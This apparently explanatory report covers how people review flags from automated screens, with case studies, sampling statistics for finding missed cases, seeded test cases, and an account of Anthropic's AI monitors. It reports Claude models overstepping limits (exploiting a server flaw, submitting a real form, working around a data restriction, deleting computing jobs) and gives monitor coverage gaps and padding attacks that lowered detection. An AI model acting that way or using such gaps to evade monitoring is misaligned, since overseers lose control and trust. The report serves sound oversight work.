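For review to be meaningful, reviewers need more than the ability to override the software. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

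Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, failed mainly because of its reviewers' intentions. Software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were supposed to check the notices. They knew enough to object and in theory had the power to do so, but their targets rewarded the number of notices issued, so many went out without a proper review.

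Better training won't fix a conflict between the reviewer's task and the employer's goals. The EDPS describes experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

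Paperwork can also discourage reviewers from using their power to override the system. The EDPS suggests that reviewers might have to explain why they reject a system's output. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after each override may stop overriding, even when they think the system is wrong. The organisation can avoid this by requiring a short reason for every decision, so that agreeing takes as much writing as disagreeing.

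### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its officials would review by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

An earlier section recommended hiding the reason for a flag until the reviewer has made a first judgment. The Dutch officials never saw the reason, so they couldn't check whether it was good. In some cases it was terrible, because the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official who had seen this could have disregarded it or complained. But with only a high score to go on, an official might reasonably assume the computer had found something suspicious and search the file until some irregularity turned up.

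The officials also had to apply harsh rules. A family could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Even an official who knew why a family had been flagged could not have reduced the debt to match the mistake. The officials therefore had limited causal power, in addition to lacking epistemic access.

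The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year the data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways. Investigators also pursued all the customers of particular childcare agencies, so not every false accusation came from the model, and better review of its flags would have helped only some of the families.

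### Cigna's claim reviews

In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that the health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx in rejecting certain claims. The system compared the test or treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, a Cigna doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

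At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, the time assumed for the invented transcripts, they would take 50,000 hours. The doctors had the medical knowledge to judge these claims and the authority to approve them. But nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors lacked epistemic access to the individual cases.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the system doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment.

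The last point is fair, although the patient may still have to pay the bill. If the check only compares two codes, software can do it as well as a doctor. Cigna could then have called the denials automatic and made them easy to challenge. A doctor's signature makes an appeal seem less worthwhile to the patient, because it suggests that somebody with medical training considered the case. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal.

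### Green's objection

Both organisations could say that a person had reviewed the cases. Green argues that policies requiring human oversight make this kind of false reassurance more likely. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, and found that they assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, while most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. As a result, he argues, the policies make a bad tool look safe enough to use.

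Green points out that the people who promote a tool can then praise its abilities while citing human review to deflect criticism. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics attacked it, the service called it merely a "second opinion" that a person had to review.

Courts can contradict themselves in a similar way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But Green observes that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may never change a sentence.

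Green proposes that a government agency complete two steps before using an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. If a tool needs constant overrides to be safe, the agency should improve or abandon it.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too sweeping. Staff in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores, and fact-checkers did better with an AI's quotations than without them. Green accepts that better design could help somewhat. These successes also support his demand for evidence, because they depended on details such as what the reviewers knew and what the software showed them. A law that merely requires "a human in the loop" doesn't distinguish between the kind of review done in Allegheny County and the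 kind done at Cigna.

### Keeping review as a right

Approving a tool in advance does not help a claimant whom the tool wrongly flags. Even a tool that is right 99% of the time makes mistakes, and a person it wrongly flags may have an explanation that no database contains. Someone has to be able to hear that explanation and change the result. Sterz and colleagues mention the related hope that people may judge unusual cases better than software does.

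There is also a moral argument for human review that doesn't depend on whether people or software make fewer mistakes. Green cites the philosopher Reuben Binns, who argues that treating people as individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. Huq is persuasive when the human makes worse decisions than the software. A defendant gains little from a tired judge who copies a risk score, or from a prejudiced one who ignores a good score.

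A right to human review is easier to defend as a right to be heard and to have a mistake corrected. But it can't be the main protection, because few people use it. If 5% of patients appeal, the insurer's decision stands for the other 95%, even when it is wrong. The CJEU noted that Article 22's prohibition applies even if the person affected never invokes it. An organisation should therefore offer review on request and also have to show, as Green proposes, that its tool and routine reviews work for people who never complain.

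### Who gets the blame

Green argues that requiring human review would shift blame from leaders to front-line staff, even if the review worked well. After Williams's wrongful arrest, the companies behind the facial-recognition system blamed the investigators. Detroit's police chief also said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detectives did investigate badly, but they had not chosen the software, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

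Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer who lacked any of these isn't responsible, even if they signed the forms. Several people can be responsible for the same outcome, so blaming a manager doesn't necessarily excuse the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues also distinguish options that don't exist from those that are merely unattractive. A Cigna doctor could have refused to sign denials in batches, though refusing might have harmed their career, so the doctors share responsibility with the people who designed the process.

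Reviewers seem to notice when they have no real choice. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. Feeling less involved may make someone less careful next time, though it doesn't prove that they are blameless.

In the invented example, a manager who cuts the time per transcript from ten minutes to four causes 22 more wrong dismissals. Each dismissal has a reviewer's name on it, so the manager's decision can look like a reviewer's mistake.

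When an operator misses an alert, the EDPS recommends asking why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage, instead of why the operator missed one. To answer that, investigators need records that show the reviewer's name and decision, how long the reviewer had, what the software displayed, and who set the pace.

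## Checking the cases that were not flagged

Reviewers' records cover only the cases that were flagged. In the invented example, ten of the 100 bad transcripts have no flag, so nobody reviews them. Even perfect reviewers could not tell whether the screen had missed ten bad transcripts or a thousand, because they would see the same flagged transcripts either way. To find out, the developer needs information about the unflagged transcripts that doesn't come from the screen.

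### Verification bias

The developer's reviewers have read only flagged transcripts. If the developer calculates the screen's sensitivity from those transcripts, it comes out at 100%, because every bad transcript the reviewers know about was flagged. Statisticians call this error *verification bias*, which arises when a screen's result affects which cases get a proper check.

Reading some unflagged cases doesn't remove the bias by itself. If the team reads all 2,088 flagged transcripts and a random tenth of the unflagged ones (9,791), it should find about one of the ten misses. If it counts only the transcripts it has read, it would estimate the sensitivity at 90 out of 91, or 99%, instead of 90%. Its estimate of the specificity would be too low, at 83% instead of 98%, because it has read all the harmless transcripts that were flagged but only a tenth of those that weren't.

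The statistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published a correction in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983). It measures the share of bad cases separately in each group and then applies it to the whole group:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{F a}{F a + U e}$$

Here $F$ and $U$ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases. The share of bad cases is $a$ among the flagged cases that somebody read and $e$, the elusion rate, among the unflagged cases that somebody read. In the example, $Fa$ is 90 and $Ue$ is 97,912 × 1/9,791, or 10, so the formula gives the correct 90%.

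The correction assumes that within each group, the cases reviewers read are as likely to be bad as the ones they didn't. Choosing cases at random makes this true on average. If reviewers choose unflagged transcripts that look odd, $e$ will be too high and the screen will seem worse than it is. If they choose short ones, $e$ may be too low. The developer can divide the groups further, for instance by the test each transcript came from, so that the assumption only has to hold within each subgroup. But a team that has read no unflagged cases can't use the formula, because $e$ is unknown.

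Prostate cancer screening shows how large the bias can be. Doctors used to offer a biopsy mainly to men with a high level of a protein called PSA in their blood. In *Effect of Verification Bias on Screening for Prostate Cancer by Measurement of Prostate-Specific Antigen* (2003), Punglia, D'Amico and colleagues studied 6,691 screened men, only 11% of whom had a biopsy. After correcting for the missing biopsies, they estimated that the usual PSA threshold would miss 82% of cancers in men under 60.

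A later trial didn't need the correction because it offered biopsies to men whatever their PSA level. Thompson, Pauler and colleagues (2004) found cancer in 15% of 2,950 men whose PSA had never gone above the threshold. Most of those cancers were of a less aggressive grade, so finding them all might have done more harm than good.

### Drawing a random sample

The developer can estimate the elusion rate in six steps:

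1. List every unflagged case and confirm that the screen ran on it. A sample can't represent a batch that is missing from the list, as one was from Anthropic's search in July 2026.
2. Decide what counts as a bad case and how many cases to read. A team that keeps drawing new samples until it gets a clean one will eventually get one.
3. Have software choose the cases at random.
4. Mix them with flagged cases and hide the scores, so that readers don't pass a transcript because the screen did.
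5. Have a second person confirm every bad case the readers report.
6. Divide the confirmed bad cases by the number read. Multiplying this rate by the number of unflagged cases gives an estimate of the misses.

Skipping the fifth step can make the estimate far too high. If reviewers wrongly uphold 5% of harmless cases, as assumed in an earlier section, they would report 150 of 3,000 harmless transcripts as bad, and the developer would conclude that the screen had missed about 4,900 bad transcripts.

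The definition in the second step affects what a clean result means. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported that a much wider search had found no break-ins as serious as the four already known. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe and says they had minimal real-world impact, so they don't contradict the earlier finding. But that finding did not mean that nothing else had happened, so a developer should estimate a separate elusion rate for each level of severity.

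If the sample contains a bad transcript, there are probably more. One in a sample of 3,000 suggests about 33 in the whole unflagged pile. The developer should deal with that case, work out why it scored so low, search the other unflagged transcripts for the same pattern and adjust the screen. The developer then needs to draw a new random sample, because the first one measured the screen before it was adjusted.

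### The rule of three

When bad cases are rare, most samples contain none. The team then needs to know how many misses a clean sample rules out.

If the elusion rate is $e$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen cases are all harmless is $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-e) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $e$, $\ln(1-e)$ is almost equal to $-e$, so the limit is

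$$e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. The next table applies it to the 97,912 unflagged transcripts, assuming as before that the screen flagged 90 bad transcripts and that a transcript takes ten minutes to read.

| Transcripts read, all harmless | Hours | Misses still possible | Sensitivity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | 979 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 167 | 294 | 23% |
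| 3,000 | 500 | 98 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 1,667 | 29 | 75% |
| 29,400 | 4,900 | 10 | 90% |

Reviewing a sample of 3,000 transcripts takes more than three weeks of the team's time (150 hours a week), and even a clean result can't rule out that the screen misses more bad transcripts than it flags. If the screen had missed exactly ten, the sample would be clean about 74% of the time, so the developer should expect a clean result from the assumed screen. A clean result would also be fairly common if the screen had missed 30.

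To limit the possible misses to ten, the team would have to read about 29,400 transcripts without finding a bad one, which would take 33 weeks. The 29,400 comes from the rule, which treats the pile as endless, and an exact calculation for a pile of this size gives about 25,000. The plan would probably fail anyway, because a sample of 29,400 would contain about three of the ten bad transcripts.

Small samples can still detect large failures. If the screen had missed 1,000 bad transcripts, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Reading the sample would take fifty hours, which is a modest amount of time to spend to learn that a screen has stopped working.

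The developer can also collect the sample gradually. An earlier section suggested mixing 86 unflagged transcripts into each week's queue. At that rate, the team would reach 3,000 after 35 weeks, but it could combine the weekly samples only if the elusion rate had stayed about the same. An AI developer may release several models in that time, and each may misbehave in new ways.

All these limits assume that readers recognise every bad transcript they open. If they recognise 80%, reading 3,000 transcripts is equivalent to reading 2,400 perfectly. The maximum number of misses then rises from 98 to 122, and the lowest possible sensitivity falls from 48% to 42%. Readers may well do worse than 80%, since the transcripts the screen missed may also be the hardest for people to recognise. If they recognise only half, the screen could have missed up to 196.

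### Lawyers and literature reviewers

In an *elusion test*, lawyers read a random sample of the documents that their software has set aside as irrelevant. A US federal court set out a careful version in 2018, in an antitrust case about chicken prices. A party that used such software had to sample 2,000 documents that the software had discarded, along with 500 that human reviewers had marked relevant and 500 that they had marked irrelevant. A lawyer who knew the case then read all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from or any earlier decision about it. The test therefore covered the reviewers' mistakes as well as the software's. According to the order, an estimated recall, or sensitivity, of around 70% to 80% would be consistent with an adequate review, though the importance of the missed documents also mattered.

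Samples of this size are more useful to lawyers than to the transcript developer, because relevant documents are usually much more common than bad transcripts. Suppose the software discards a million documents, reviewers find 50,000 relevant ones among the rest, and a sample of 2,000 discarded documents contains no relevant ones. The software could still have missed up to 1,500 relevant documents, but recall would be at least 97%. If the reviewers had found only 90 relevant documents, recall could be as low as 6% with the same sample result.

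Scientists who review the literature on a question face a similar problem. Software may rank thousands of abstracts by likely relevance, and the scientists want to stop reading once the rest are nearly all irrelevant. In *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (2020), Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a test for when to stop. Reviewers read in ranked order for a while, then draw unread abstracts at random. They stop when the random draws turn up so few relevant papers that this would be very unlikely if the reviewers had found less than a chosen share of all the relevant papers, such as 95%.

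For example, suppose the reviewers have found 95 relevant papers and have 1,000 abstracts left. If six or more of those are relevant, they have found less than 95% of the relevant papers. To rule this out with 95% confidence, they would have to read about 390 of the 1,000, chosen at random, and find no relevant ones. In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's tests on past reviews, the method reliably reached its target but saved only 17% of the reading on average. Methods with looser stopping rules can save more, but their users don't know how many relevant papers they have missed.

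### Cheaper checks

A team that can't review thousands of randomly chosen unflagged cases has several other options. They all find missed cases with less reviewing, but none gives the same assurance about the unflagged cases as a whole.

The developer can concentrate on transcripts that were nearly flagged. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts contain seven of the ten misses. A random sample of 3,000 from all the unflagged transcripts would find at least one miss only about a quarter of the time. If the developer reads 2,500 of those 5,000 and 500 of the other 92,912, the chance rises to 99%. Statisticians call this a *stratified* sample. Its weakness is that if the developer finds no misses among the 500, there could still be up to 557 in the larger group, whereas finding none in a random sample of 3,000 would leave up to 98 among all the unflagged transcripts.

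The developer also has to weight the results. Each bad transcript from the high-scoring group stands for two, because the team read half of that group. A bad transcript from the rest would stand for about 186. If the developer treated the 3,000 transcripts as a purely random sample, it would estimate about 114 misses instead of ten.

Banks use *below-the-line testing* to sample transactions just below an alert threshold, as U.S. Bank did. Reviewing only a few of these transactions can expose a serious problem. But if none of the bank's rules cover a money launderer's method, he will have a low score, and testing near the threshold won't find him.

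A second screen can find cases that the first one missed if it relies on different evidence. Suppose the first screen reads what the agent wrote and the second reads only network logs. If the second finds 60 bad transcripts and the first had flagged 54 of them, this suggests the first has a sensitivity of 90%. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch.

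The estimate is only right if the transcripts the first screen misses are no harder for the second to catch. Two screens that both rely on an agent's account of its own actions will tend to miss the same cases, and their agreement will make them look more sensitive than they are. Checks that work differently are more informative. Anthropic once trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's audit didn't detect the problem, but its monitoring did.

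Reports from employees and users can reveal misses that no internal check was designed to find. Anthropic's employees report odd behaviour through an internal chat system, and users complain by email or on social media. But people can't report harm they don't notice, and nobody knows what share of the noticeable harm they do report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) acknowledges that the company had made only a modest effort to test how reliable such reports were, and was not confident that they would reveal every important kind of problem.

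Outside experts can look for cases that a screening tool missed, but they need access to the raw cases. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and they expect future reviews to have different terms. Reviewers who see only such a report can find a flaw in its argument, but they can't find a bad transcript that the company overlooked.

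### Tests with known bad cases

The developer can also run the screen on transcripts it already knows are bad. This measures sensitivity directly, without requiring reviewers to read thousands of harmless transcripts to find each miss. In February, Anthropic reported that its monitor had caught 91% of 187 artificial transcripts containing subtle attacks, and all 37 in a simpler set supplied by UK AISI. By the rule of three, even catching 37 out of 37 is consistent with a miss rate of 8% on such cases.

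The larger problem is that the result depends on which bad cases the developer chooses. In April, Anthropic published these results for a newer monitor:

| Known bad cases | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| A difficult public test set | 87% |
| The same set, after a long stretch of harmless text | 63% |
| The same set, with long harmless text before and after | 32% |
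| The best attack by a METR staff member | about 0% |

Anthropic points out that the fourth row is less like real use, because the monitor normally runs many times during one transcript. The METR attacker had also spent weeks studying the system, unlike an agent in the middle of a task. Still, anyone who saw only the first row would think the monitor missed nothing. Testing a screen on known bad cases shows how well it detects the kinds of misbehaviour people have thought of, but unflagged transcripts may contain other kinds.

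A screen with several stages also needs to be tested as a whole. The second stage of Anthropic's monitoring, which filters out false alarms, discards about 95% of the first stage's flags. When Anthropic added five known bad transcripts to a day of real traffic, the second stage passed on four. With so few cases, the true share of bad transcripts it passes on could be from about 28% to 99%. The company regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on sensitivity. In two incidents, Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but the second didn't pass them on, probably because it focuses on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

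### What Anthropic's monitors cover

A monitor can miss a bad action because it classifies the action as harmless or because it never reads it. Anthropic's monitors read records of Claude's work inside the company after the work is done, and the company's 2026 reports give unusually detailed figures for how much the monitors read.

In February, the main monitor ran on at least 10% of the code edits and commands produced by Claude Code, the company's coding tool, for more than 90% of employees. A small minority had opted out, for example because they worked with private user data. The monitor produced about 10,000 flags a week. Software filtered and summarised them, and a researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

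By April there were two monitors. One read only the model's output, including its reasoning, while the other also read the prompts. They covered most employees' use of the models, at rates that depended on the kind of traffic:

| Internal traffic | Share read | Bad actions needed for a 95% chance that the monitor reads one |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | All | 1 |
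| Actions by the most common agent software, with prompts | 25% | 11 |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use, with prompts | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| An extra sample of all traffic, with prompts | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three in reverse, so at low sampling rates the number of bad actions needed is about three divided by the rate. This calculation assumes that each bad action occurs in a separate exchange. The second monitor also read everything the first one flagged.

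Coverage is better in long sessions, because a monitor that samples one action can also see the earlier ones. If it samples each action independently at 25%, it has a 94% chance of seeing an action followed by nine more. It has only a 25% chance of seeing the last action in the session, so a model that does something harmful and then stops is harder to catch. According to rud.is, the rates were the same in August, except that the 0.02% sample was inconsistent. About half of the text from common agent software reached the second monitor at some point.

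Anthropic argues that the gaps probably cause a fixed loss of sensitivity and that the model probably wouldn't exploit them deliberately. When researchers asked Mythos Preview to guess the weaknesses, it didn't mention the most important ones. This is weak evidence for the argument, because a model that planned to use a gap would have a reason not to name it. The argument is more convincing for models that misbehave often, because even light sampling will eventually catch frequent misbehavior. In February the company claimed only that it would probably detect a model that attempted many clearly suspicious actions.

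The table does not include some traffic. In April the monitors did not cover reinforcement learning, which had a separate monitoring system, or most evaluations. In February, no monitoring of customers' use was aimed at sabotage, although other tools screened for misuse such as work on biological weapons. Anthropic kept records of all its reinforcement learning and most evaluations, so it could search them later, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. It has since extended the monitors to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

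Anthropic reported in April that researchers had spent tens of hours checking the models that monitor its training and score its automated behaviour tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts they read at random, by keyword or in other ways that did not depend on those models' scores, and they did not find many important problems that the models had missed.

This is the right kind of check, but Anthropic reports only the hours spent, not how many transcripts the researchers read at random. If they had spent 50 hours at ten minutes per transcript and chosen a third of the transcripts at random, they would have read 100 random transcripts. Even if all 100 had been harmless, up to 3% of the unflagged transcripts could still have been bad. In the invented example, that would be more than 2,900 misses.

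## Measuring how well the reviewers do

Many of the calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise 80% of the bad transcripts they open. A real developer would have to measure this rate, because there is almost no public evidence on it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors now do most of the review of AI research work at frontier AI companies, but no company has published a test of how well people review the cases those monitors escalate.

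### Override rates

The easiest measures to get come from records the review software already keeps. The *override rate* is the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, and the *agreement rate* is the share they uphold. The table shows how four reviewers would perform on the 2,088 flags in the invented example. The careful reviewer recognises 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly upholds 5% of harmless ones, as assumed earlier.

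| Reviewer (assumed numbers) | Override rate | Decisions that are correct | Bad transcripts caught, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses every flag unread | 100% | 95.7% | 0 |
| Reads carefully | 91.8% | 94.3% | 72 |
| Upholds 172 flags at random | 91.8% | 88.2% | 7 |
| Upholds every flag unread | 0% | 4.3% | 90 |

The careful reviewer is correct less often than the reviewer who dismisses every flag. The careful reviewer also has the same override rate as the one who picks flags at random, so a manager who saw only override rates could not distinguish between them.

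*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because an operator who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes isn't reviewing it. This would expose a reviewer who upholds every flag, but 95.7% of the screen's flags are wrong, so a reviewer who dismisses them all would have an override rate close to the error rate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

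Auditors should reread cases where the reviewer gave the answer that takes the least effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking for rubber-stamping by auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the tool. That would suit Viogén, the Spanish risk tool whose recommendations police officers followed in 95% of cases. A careless reviewer of flagged transcripts, however, will mostly dismiss the flags, so auditors should sample dismissals there.

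A sudden change in the override rate is worth investigating, but it may only mean that that week's cases were different. To find out whether the reviewers have changed, the developer needs cases whose answers it already knows.

### Planting cases with known answers

A *seeded case* is a case with a known answer, added to the queue to test reviewers. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea back to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it for industrial inspectors and people monitoring radar.

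Airports have the most experience with mixing test cases into reviewers' real work. They use *threat image projection* (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. TIP also gives screeners more threats to find, which should make them less likely to miss rare ones.

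The closest parallel to a queue of flagged cases comes from a test that Maguire and Dunn planned for US aviation authorities. They wanted to use TIP with the people who decided whether checked bags flagged by an automated explosives detector held real threats.

An AI developer could seed its transcript queue in six steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers. Confirmed past break-ins are the most realistic. Staff can also tell an agent to misbehave in a closed test system, which produces genuine commands and matching logs.
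2. Make each case fit the queue. Its dates, project names and outside records should look current. Running it through the screen gives it a genuine score and reason for the flag.
3. Have two people who won't be tested confirm the answer, and drop any case they can recognise as a test.
4. Insert the seeds at random times, spread across all the reviewers.
5. Record each reviewer's first and final judgments, as for any other case.
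6. Reveal the seed after the final judgment, and remove it before anyone acts on it. Otherwise a team could be blamed for a break-in that never happened.

Like airport screeners, reviewers should know in advance that the queue contains planted test cases, but not which cases they are. When reviewers miss one, the developer should show them the evidence they overlooked.

Writing good seeds takes several attempts. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an effort to plant 100 errors in research papers, ten in each, to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models caught them easily. The better ones often came from deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. A developer could likewise take a harmless transcript and delete the permission for something the agent later did. The agent's words stay genuine, and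 only a reviewer who checks the permissions will notice the violation.

Seeds can't test for misbehaviour that nobody has imagined. They measure detection of the seeded classes, "not of errors no one thought to seed" (*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, 2026).

### What 40 out of 50 means

If the team reads the 774 highest-scoring flags and 86 random unflagged transcripts each week, as an earlier section suggested, its 150 hours leave time for 40 more transcripts, or 160 over four weeks. It could use 50 of these for bad seeds, 60 for harmless seeds and 50 for second readings of real flags. Seeds would then make up about 3% of the month's 3,600 transcripts, within the airports' range.

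If the reviewers catch 40 of the 50 bad seeds, their estimated catch rate is 80%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a percentage, gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is 0.8, $n$ is 50 and $z$ is 1.96. The result is about 67% to 89%. Of the 75 bad transcripts among each week's top flags, the reviewers might therefore be catching as few as 50 or as many as 67.

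Scores for individual reviewers are much less certain than the team's score. If five reviewers share the work, each sees ten planted bad cases a month. For a reviewer who catches eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 49% to 94%.

Buser and colleagues studied this problem with 1.2 million TIP results from 728 screeners at a European airport. They randomly split each screener's results in half and checked whether the people who did well in one half also did well in the other. This measures *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 TIP images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough first indication. For decisions that affect someone's job, the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average, and reaching 0.9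 took 481.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes $k$ times as long:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If 100 seeds give a reliability of 0.7, ten seeds ($k = 0.1$) give 0.19. About 81% of the variation in the reviewers' monthly scores would then be due to luck, assuming the reviewers differ about as much as the airport screeners did. A manager who disciplined the lowest-scoring reviewer each month would mostly be punishing bad luck.

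### What airports learned about seeds

Threat image projection (TIP) scores reflect real skill. Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. That corresponds to about an 85% chance of passing, compared with 79% for an average screener.

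But screeners found a larger share of the fictional items than of the real ones, so a developer should expect its reviewers to do worse on real cases than on seeds. The average TIP score also rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. They suggest replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

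Some images are also obviously fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw, such as a bomb passing through the solid heel of a shoe, or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) then had 83 other screeners search the same images. The visual flaws raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point, while leaving out simple baggage lowered it by about ten points. The developer should therefore worry less about small glitches in its seeds than about putting them all in short, simple transcripts.

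The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had trouble with how it ran its tests, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the audit office of the US Congress. The TSA had switched TIP off on some new X-ray machines for long periods because the software was incompatible. Nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP results at all in 2013. (GAO has since closed its recommendation on the missing data as implemented.)

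The TSA's covert tests had the opposite problem and overstated how well screeners did. Local staff ran them, and screeners did worse when a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports. Officials had already suspected that some tests weren't staying secret, because certain airports had high detection rates compared with others on the same tests. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted also said they had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognize. The gap between local and contractor tests shrank after the TSA discussed the results with the airports' security directors. A developer can avoid inflated results by having someone outside the review team choose the test cases and insert them among the real ones.

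### Harmless seeds and tests of the whole process

TIP usually records only whether screeners find the fictional threats, so a screener can raise their score by rejecting more bags. Buser and colleagues couldn't correct for this because they had only total counts of rejected bags, many of which were rejected for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. Airports that insert images of whole bags can include some without a threat, which lets them measure false alarms too.

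The transcript developer can use as seeds harmless cases that the screen wrongly flagged and outside records cleared. Each keeps its original flag, including any alarming reason given. If a reviewer judges such a case harmless before seeing the flag but upholds the flag after seeing it, the reviewer has deferred to the screen. A reviewer who dismisses every case will pass all 60 harmless seeds and fail all 50 bad ones, so the developer needs the results for both kinds.

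Reviewers can also defer to the screen when it misses a bad case. The developer can test for this by putting a few of the bad seeds among the unflagged transcripts and checking whether reviewers abandon a correct suspicion when they learn that the screen didn't flag the case.

Seeds placed in the queue test only the reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring how reliably the whole process catches problems, including gaps in coverage and monitor failures. The developer can do this by inserting the seeds before the screen runs. With the higher threshold, the assumed screen flags 75% of bad transcripts and reviewers recognise 80% of those, so the process should catch about 60 of 100 seeds. If it catches only 40, the developer can check how many seeds reached a reviewer.

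### Time, agreement and later outcomes

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends comparing the median review time with the time available. Very short reviews are more informative than long ones, because nobody can read a 40-page transcript in 30 seconds, but a case may stay open for 20 minutes only because the reviewer stepped away. Averages can also mislead, since a reviewer who spends one minute on half the cases and 19 minutes on the rest averages ten. A quick decision can still be right if the case is the twentieth copy of a known false alarm, so somebody should read a sample of the fastest dismissals before drawing conclusions.

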